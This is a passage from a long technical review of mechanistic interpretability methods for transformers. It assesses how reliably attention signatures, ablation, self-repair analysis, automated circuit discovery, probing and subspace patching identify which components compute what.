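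The ablation result may also be circular, since removing heads selected for raising the answer's logit will naturally lower it. Gema and colleagues respond that ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer from outside the needle, did no more harm than ablating random heads. But a head that *lowers* the answer's logit when it reads the needle also gets a negative score, so this group may contain both kinds, which makes the control weaker. A better argument is that ablating the selected heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near their normal levels, although both also require the model to output the right token.

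The older retrieval score still finds useful heads. Ma and Okazaki trained models to prefer their normal answers to the answers they gave with retrieval heads disabled. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on a long-context benchmark from 46.40 to 48.68, while disabling other heads instead raised it to 47.19. The gains were smaller in Qwen3-8B, where disabling random heads worked slightly better than disabling retrieval heads at this length. The score seems to be a reasonable guide for literal copying, and its main fault is that it misses heads that transform what they read.

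### Training a signature into a network

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether a stronger signature leads to stronger reliance. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The probability that an exercise preceded a natural text fell steadily from 50 percent at the start of training to zero at the end. Other models received exercises with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds, and a comparison group received only natural text. Models of the same size had the same number of training updates, so the exercises displaced some natural text.

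At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises strengthened the induction signature. Induction heads were slightly more numerous and appeared two or three layers earlier. Few-shot performance did not reliably improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model trained with exercises came within 0.3 points of the natural-text model at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming the next item in a series, the exercises made little difference in the smaller models, and the largest model did clearly better without them.

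At 1 billion parameters, however, the exercises did not strengthen the signature either. The natural-text model had higher induction scores, with 12 heads scoring above zero compared with six. It also performed better, so this result is not an example of signature and function diverging.

Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores and measured the change on the simpler tasks, relative to each intact model. The figures in parentheses are for removing the same number of random heads.

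| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward copying | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed copying | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

At every size, removing these heads harmed the natural-text model the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism in a network does not necessarily make the network depend on it.

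The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Removing random heads improved one model by 17 percent, so the measurements are noisy. Subtracting the effect of random removal changes the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model trained on forward copying loses 14.1 points and the natural-text model loses 10.4. The selection rule was also loose. It took the top 2 percent of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. No layer had more than 24 heads, so in practice the rule took one head from every layer. In the smallest natural-text model, only three of the 12 selected heads had an induction score above zero.

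The smaller losses also have two possible explanations. The network may never have used the extra induction heads. Or, as Sabry and Belz suggest but did not test, early exposure to copying may have produced several heads that can replace one another, in which case the network could still rely on induction as much as before. Ordinary training can also separate a head's signature from its causal role, as with the heads that seem to move from induction to function-vector behavior.

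### Selective attention without an effect

Sharply focused attention is a poor guide to whether a head matters. Kadem and Zheng describe how Voita and colleagues removed each of the 48 heads of a six-layer translation model. Removing 17 of them substantially reduced translation quality, while some heads with easily interpreted attention patterns were dispensable.

A small example comes from TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of labeled examples and predicts the label of a new row. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, gave it data that followed the rule y = a · b + c. They measured how focused each head was by the entropy of its attention, scaled to run from 0, when all of it goes to one place, to 1, when the head spreads it evenly:

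entropy = −(1/log F) · Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

F is the number of places the head can attend to, which is four here. A head that puts 94 percent of its attention on one place and 2 percent on each of the others has an entropy of 0.21.

In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 both had an attention entropy of 0.22. Ablating head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer, while ablating head 0 had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues soundly conclude that selective attention is not enough to make a head necessary. But entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not where it goes. The two heads may have attended to different columns, so the result doesn't prove that heads with the same attention pattern can have different effects. The study also covers only two artificial datasets.

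This question also matters to biologists who read a model's attention as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested that interpretation in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships. He then removed heads and tested how well attention predicted which genes would change after an experimenter suppressed a gene. He measured this with AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

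| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the drops from removing regulatory heads was statistically significant, while removing this set of random heads caused a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations had changed the network at all. Removing regulatory heads moved its output logits 23 times as much as removing random heads, so the regulatory heads do affect the output, but they seem to contribute nothing to this particular prediction.

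The way the test was set up may partly explain the null result. The starting score of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the test took its predictions from that layer, removing anything from later layers could not have changed them. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same, while disabling an MLP block in layer 8 lowered it. Attention matched the database best in the late layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads may have been too late in the network to affect the measurement.

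Other results from the same study are stronger evidence against the label because they don't depend on ablation. A gene's variability alone predicted the changes with an AUROC of 0.881, and adding attention to a model that used three such simple statistics did not improve its predictions. Correcting for how active the genes were also removed much of the match with the database. The heads' attention may fit the known regulatory relationships largely because it follows general properties of the genes.

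### When other components compensate

In the cases so far, the signature may have suggested a larger causal role than the component had. Ablation can also make a component's role look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues discovered that when the name mover heads were ablated in the circuit for sentences about Ruth and Omar, later heads made up for part of the loss. They called these *backup heads* because they contribute little while the name movers are working.

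*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behavior in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. It compares two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *ablation effect* is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because it also includes any damage to later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so it had not learned to compensate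 that way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablation removes all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The drop in the logit is less than half of the head's contribution.

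Researchers have found self-repair for many late heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the effect that ablation had removed. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the size after the ablation and nothing else responds, the change is

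Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling restores nearly two-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. Zero-ablating a helpful head can shrink the residual stream so much that the correct logit increases.

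A null result can also come from a coding mistake. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy one to make, in which the code zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the network has already mixed the heads together. This damages every head a little and removes none. A measure that has hit its floor or ceiling can also hide an effect. In the code word example, "heron" led "falcon" by 2 logits, so an ablation that cut that lead by 1.5 would leave the network's accuracy unchanged. The same paper warns against trusting positive results without matched controls. In its experiment, the advantage of the selected heads over random ones was weak at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger replication (p = 0.274).

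### Single heads and groups

The obvious remedy is to remove a head together with its suspected backups. Suppose either of two heads can keep the logit of "heron" at 9, and removing both lowers it to 4. Removing one head has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 5. One way to divide this effect between the heads is the Shapley value, which averages a head's effect over every order in which the heads could be removed. Each head has an effect of 0 if removed first and 5 if removed second, so each gets 2.5. Kendiukhov recommends this method after finding that the effects of single components did not add up to the total in at least 10 of 16 comparisons.

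Components that serve the same step produce the opposite pattern. The effects of removing them separately add up to more than the effect of removing them together, as in Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing five induction heads, removing the rest of the larger "community" of heads they belong to, and removing the whole community. In the four models where removing the five heads alone had an effect, the two separate effects added up to well over the effect of removing the whole community.

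It is also hard to tell what was special about the removed heads when the group is large. In Pythia 2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it eliminated 97.1 percent of the benefit from repeated text. A random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the community had to include 222 of the community's heads, and removing that set eliminated 90.5 percent of the benefit.

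The difference between groups and single heads also matters for the results of Gema and colleagues, who ranked heads both by logit contribution and by patching each one from a normal run into a run without a usable needle. The top ten heads in the two rankings had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They suggest that other heads may compensate for some of the high-scoring ones, which would hide the effect of a single head. But this explanation fits their patching test poorly, because the test is a form of denoising, which tends to find heads that have backups and miss heads that depend on one another. The logit score may also be too high for some heads because later layers cancel their output. Either way, the collapse after removing 50 heads is evidence about the group and doesn't establish that each head in it retrieves anything.

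### Which test was wrong?

Whether a signature has produced a false positive depends on what the label means. Head 8 in the code word example attends to the earlier answer, so a label that describes only this attention is correct. The label is a false positive only if it also means that the head helps the network answer.

| Finding | Probable error | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends to the answer but writes nothing toward it | False positive of the signature | Measure what the head writes |
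| The head attends to one word and writes another | False negative of a signature that requires a match | Measure what the head writes |
| Training strengthened the signature, but removing the top heads does little | False positive if the network never used them; false negative of the ablation if they replace one another | Remove all heads with the signature together |
| Attention is selective, but ablation has no effect on the task | False positive for that task | Confirm that the measurement could have detected an effect, then test other tasks |
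| The head contributes, but later components make up for its loss | False negative of the ablation | Compare the direct effect with the ablation effect |

We would first measure head 8's direct effect on the logit of "heron". If the head normally adds 3 and the logit stays at 9 without it, self-repair has made up the missing 3 and the ablation has failed to detect a real contributor. If the head adds nothing directly, it is probably idle on this prompt, although it could still affect the logit through other heads, as previous-token heads do. Patching the connections from head 8 to later heads would test this.

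## Do causal tests agree on which components make up a circuit?

Causal tests often disagree about which components make up a circuit. Two methods can return quite different lists for the same network and task, and so can two runs of the same method. Some of the disagreement is noise that researchers can reduce, and some arises because the methods measure different effects. Several sets of connections can also produce the same behavior, in which case even careful testing won't yield a single list.

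### Two methods on the same task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two automated methods on five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and the sentences about Ruth and Omar. EAP-IG uses averaged slopes to estimate the effect of patching a component. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the slope with a score that it passes back layer by layer from the output, keeping the total constant. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10 percent of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

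They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If one method selects heads 2, 3 and 5 for the code word task and another selects heads 3, 5, 7 and 9, the circuits share two of five heads, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4. A difference in size also lowers the index. A circuit of 5 heads entirely inside a circuit of 20 scores only 0.25.

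The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did.

The high overlap between tasks partly follows from the size of the circuits. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of EAP-IG's circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit containing a tenth of the components has 23. A method that selects almost only MLP blocks must therefore choose nearly the same ones for every task. Circuit size doesn't explain why the two methods disagree about a single task. Their scores for the same components on the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36, although both methods estimate the effect of the same swap.

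### Necessary for this task, or for every task?

Ablation can show that a circuit is necessary for addition even if the circuit isn't specific to addition. To check for this, Li and Subramani measured how much a task's accuracy dropped when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average drop when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. They call the difference the *specificity gap*. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. They also measured *reuse*, the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

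| | Whole components | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of whole components were consistent across examples, and on most tasks ablating them did more harm than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, so they would pass an ordinary test of necessity. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. For the sentences about Ruth and Omar, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. The conclusions held when Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

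In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink. These look like general-purpose components that the network needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani point out that this overlap may be how networks generalize rather than a fault in the circuits. But it weakens the common inference that two tasks share an algorithm because their circuits share components. One study that made this inference found that two circuits in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 percent of their attention heads. Shared MLP blocks can't explain that figure, however, because it covers only heads.

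### Different connections, similar performance

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying only how common the tokens were, with the task and discovery method (ACDC) fixed. Each prompt contains a sequence of five tokens, followed by a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the same five-token sequence again. The model then has to supply the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

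Circuits found for different word-frequency bands worked nearly as well on one another's prompts as on their own. In Pythia 1.4B, they were right 88 percent of the time on their own band and 86 percent on the others. Yet the circuits differed in ways that could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model copies rare words by a separate route. In the four larger models, rarer words produced larger circuits, and in all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, though the difference in average Jaccard index was only 0.01 to 0.03. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern *phantom specialization*.

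In the same model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 percent on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this asymmetry, which the averages don't show, to the circuits for common words being smaller. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, rarer words did not consistently produce larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

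They also took the connections common to all five conditions, added the ones they describe as specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the band the connections came from. But in all five models, the gain matches the entire difference in accuracy between the common connections and the full circuit. The added set may therefore have included connections that several bands share, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems.

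To check that their test does not always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers built a case in which circuits should differ. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these networks, ablation had already confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate routes, at least when they are this distinct.

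Researchers usually keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, which can hide all of this. In Pythia 1.4B, doing so raised the common core's accuracy from 12 to about 97 percent, which made the core look like a complete circuit.

It is harder to establish whether the 75 circuits represent "one mechanism", the phrase used in the paper's title. The researchers swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94 percent of the time. But this worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed regardless of how the model had computed it. Better evidence for a shared mechanism is that the common core contains a disproportionate share of the previous-token heads and, in the larger models, of the induction heads.

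*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It varied the prompts and the researcher's choices, such as the ablation, metric and size cutoff. The resulting circuits were more stable than random sets of the same size, but they agreed in function hardly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both results could be right if circuits are interchangeable when only word frequency changes but differ in function when the method changes.

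### Counting every valid explanation

In a small enough network, researchers can examine every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the function perfectly on its own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways.

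Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Several algorithms compute exclusive or, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team tested two algorithms with interchange interventions, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four functions.

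These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. The exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. If the purpose is to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets us do so reliably might be enough.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found more than one circuit for the same task in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that handles the sentences about Ruth and Omar, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the network's roughly 32,500 connections. Each favored the right name every time when everything else was set to zero. They shared 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.04), compared with about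 46 expected for random sets of these sizes. Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads because they consider both circuits active during normal operation.

Fewer alternative circuits survive when a circuit has to reproduce more of the network's output. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method, called edge pruning, and required only that the circuit favor the right name, the least similar circuits had an index of 0.06. When the circuit had to match the network's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest index was 0.34. They treat this added stability as a side effect of the broader objective. It also suggests that some of the alternatives passed only because the test was lenient.

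Their smallest circuit shows the danger of a lenient test. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, the circuit favors the right name 86.7 percent of the time. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. Nothing feeds its queries or keys in this circuit, so it presumably attends evenly to every position. It would then suppress "Omar", which occurs twice, more than "Ruth", which occurs once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by in effect counting how often each name occurs, rather than by the steps that Wang and colleagues traced in the intact network.

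### When two ablations disagree about the same neurons

The choice of ablation can determine whether a group of neurons seems to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also barely changed the lead.

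The neurons' values were almost the same for every question. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2.6 on the question about France and 2.5 on the question about Sweden. Zeroing it removes 2.6, but swapping in the Sweden value changes it by only 0.1. The network depends on this constant signal, yet the signal seems to carry no information about which city is the capital. Zero ablation would put these neurons in the circuit and resampling would leave them out, and both results would be correct.

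Slope-based estimates of an ablation's effect can be misleading when they assume a different replacement value from the one the ablation uses. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system that is small enough to test every type of connection. The estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when both assumed the same replacement value, but only 0.13 when the estimates assumed zero and the measurements used an average.

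Yavuz's second experiment followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz used smaller models and similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz took 12 neurons and patched every subset of them (4,096 in all) with values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, like "Simba" in the riddle. Patching all 12 switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough.

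Disrupting either subset was enough to change the answer, so neither is a spare for the other. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits and patching each neuron reduces the lead by 0.6. Patching any four neurons then switches the answer, and a group of 12 contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 5, switching the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine drawn from the 12 must share at least six. Yavuz found that effects roughly added up and that separate subsets were more common when the lead was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

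### Connections that recur

Repeating the search can separate stable structure from noise. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiment, 57 to 82 percent of the connections common to all five conditions appeared in all three extractions, compared with 1 to 2 percent of the connections found in only one condition. Keeping the connections found in at least three of the five conditions restored nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in circuits built from learned features. The circuits differed between prompts, but the most predictive features recurred 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

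Chen and colleagues doubt that circuits found by different searches share a common core. Across 20 searches from different random starting points, only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. But this is a very strict standard, since a connection with a 90 percent chance of being in each circuit has only a 12 percent chance of being in all 20. Their results also show that recurring connections matter a lot, since a set of 11 was over 90 percent accurate on its own. But a connection can recur without being indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections in their smallest circuit left the otherwise intact network at least 99.8 percent accurate, while removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31 percent.

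Some of the instability comes from treating an uncertain estimate as certain. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a connection's causal effect varies considerably from prompt to prompt, even when they measure it exactly. An average over a limited sample is therefore uncertain, and a small difference in that average can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. They recommend rerunning the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

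Better procedures can make circuit discovery more consistent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces an estimator whose circuits are more stable than EAP-IG's when the data is resampled and reproduce the behavior about as well. Different sentence templates still produce different circuits. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from runs with different random seeds. High agreement between runs of one method doesn't show that another method would find the same circuit, since a biased procedure can return the same wrong circuit every time.

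### Training a circuit small enough to check

Another approach is to change the network so that its circuit is easier to verify. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) removes the weakest connections in rounds. After each cut, it trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output probabilities through the remaining connections. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 points and the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5 percent.

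Across four behaviors and eight models, this procedure gave smaller circuits in 30 of 32 cases than EAP-IG found in the unaltered models. On average, they were smaller by a factor of 8.1. Senthil Kumar ran each case three times, and 19 of the 96 circuits had at most 13 connections, few enough to test every subset. In 11 of these, no smaller subset was sufficient. The other eight contained unnecessary connections, and in the worst case the procedure kept 12 connections when three were sufficient.

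The result describes an altered network, which may not compute the answer the way the original did. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 percent of test examples. In a typical run, EAP-IG's circuit for the original model also contained all of the condensed circuit's connections, while a random set contained 8 percent of them. Some of this overlap is expected, because the condensation procedure also uses EAP-IG to rank connections. GPT-2 provides a more independent check. Its condensed circuit for the sentences about Ruth and Omar had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 to which Wang and colleagues had assigned roles.

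The exhaustive tests cover only subsets of each condensed circuit. They can prove that no smaller part of the circuit is sufficient, but a different set of connections in the same network might perform the task equally well.

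## Does passing causal tests show what a component computes?

Even if every method returned the same list of components, researchers would still have to work out what each one does. They usually test whether removing a component damages a behavior, whether information about the task can be read from its activation, and whether restoring that activation repairs the damage. A component can pass all three tests without doing the job researchers attribute to it.

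### Reading information from a component

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained to predict a label from a component's activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a probe can distinguish addition prompts from subtraction prompts using only one head's output, the operation is *decodable* from that head.

Probing changes nothing inside the network, so it can't show that the network uses the information a probe decodes. In the code word example, ablating head 8 has no effect, but a probe might still decode "heron" from the head's output.

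Decodability is also very common. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected attention heads whose removal hurt performance on one type of task, and found that the task type was at least as easy to decode from random heads in the same layers.

### Four kinds of evidence about one head

Quirke's study distinguishes four properties that researchers often treat as one: necessity, decodability, repair within the same prompt, and transfer to another prompt. It covers three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of short questions: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. For each type, Quirke looked for attention heads whose removal harmed performance on that type much more than on any other.

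The results for clock times in the model Qwen2.5-7B looked promising at first. The leading head was 0.0, the first head in the first layer.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the top five heads | The right answer loses 1.875 nats of log probability; other question types lose at most 0.486 |
| Decodability | Train a probe on the heads' outputs | The probe can identify the question type |
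| Same-prompt repair | Remove head 0.0, then restore its output over the prompt | 82 percent of the damage disappears; restoring it over the answer repairs only 6 percent |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Insert head 0.0's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | No specific transfer of addition |

Suppose the model has to answer "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" and we replace head 0.0's output with its output from a source prompt, "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" If the head's output makes later layers add, the answer should move from 3:00 toward 7:00. In the experiment, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this would suggest that the patch transferred addition.

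In the control, the source and target prompts required the same operation, so there was no new operation to transfer. Yet the source prompt's answer gained even more, 1.338 nats, and other candidate answers also became more likely, including impossible ones. Quirke concludes that the patch instead moved general information about the source prompt. This makes sense for a first-layer head, which reads only the token embeddings, because copying its output at every position brings in traces of the source prompt's words and numbers.

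Another control used a source prompt with the same answer as the target but a different operation. On comparison questions in Mistral, patching five heads reduced the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 73 to 64.5 percent. The same-answer control reduced it from 72.5 to 60 percent, so the first drop does not by itself show that the model switched to a different comparison.

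Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The paper's main table includes eight heads or sets of heads whose output over the prompt repaired most of the damage, but none of them transferred the operation cleanly. Some had almost no effect, one moved the answer in the wrong direction, and others did no better than the controls.

These failures are weaker evidence about decodability than the paper's title suggests, because many of the probe results concern the question type rather than the operation. On Mistral's comparison questions, a probe that read the top five heads together identified the question type 91 percent of the time. But a probe on the leading head alone identified the relation, such as "largest" or "closest", only 4 percent of the time, so this head's failure to transfer a relation is unsurprising.

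A further experiment on Qwen avoids this problem. In prompts of the form (a ± b) × c, a probe could easily tell whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke tried to switch the operation by adding to the residual stream the direction that separates the two, but the model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 10.9 percent. For one of the two switches, though, the intervention barely affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

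### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a successful one. Quirke checked this with a function vector already known to carry a task. Inserting the vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. In the head experiments, the transfer also had to override an explicit instruction, so this control doesn't show that it could have succeeded.

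Results were more encouraging in one of three runs training a small transformer on addition and subtraction. The operation was concentrated in a single state in the residual stream, and intervening on that state switched the operation in 94 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for the best random control. The other two runs formed no such state and were inconclusive. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the chat models lack a portable "add" signal. It could be in MLP blocks, in directions of the residual stream or in groups of heads that the study didn't test.

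Even if a head conclusively failed a causal test, that would rule out only one role. A head that doesn't select the operation may still be essential for reading the prompt, or may help produce the answer. Head 23.12 in Qwen looked like an arithmetic head in the original screen, but restoring its output over the answer repaired all of the damage, while restoring it over the prompt repaired 2 percent. When Quirke let the model write out its answers, removing the head lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by as much as 10 points on other questions, mostly about clock times, so it seems to support answers more generally.

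### Patching through a pathway the network doesn't use

Researchers can also look for a role inside a component. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, so patching a whole component may move several features at once. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction v:

a_patched = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

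Here a_A and a_B are the activations on prompts A and B, and v has length 1. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns v by adjusting it until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a subspace of a network's activations can succeed for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

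If we run this network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would get the same output if the network stored x along that direction, even though it normally carries x through the third unit, which the patch doesn't change. Because the first unit varies with x, the patch switches on the second unit, whose path to the output is what Makelov and colleagues call a *dormant pathway*.

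They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Ruth and Omar. To avoid the repeated name, the network tracks whether that name came first or second at the start of the sentence. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction carrying this information in the residual stream and in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed. Above 100 percent, the wrong name leads on average.

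| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction has no effect on the next step. In the MLP block, the output matrix cancels this part, and in the residual stream, the name mover heads don't read it. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, but the MLP direction failed them. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly *increased* the correct name's lead. The researchers also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the direction doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

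Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the test for a disconnected part to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree genuinely carries x. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction changes the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test also rejects the right answer. They consider such directions real facts about the network's geometry and see no reason to call them illusions.

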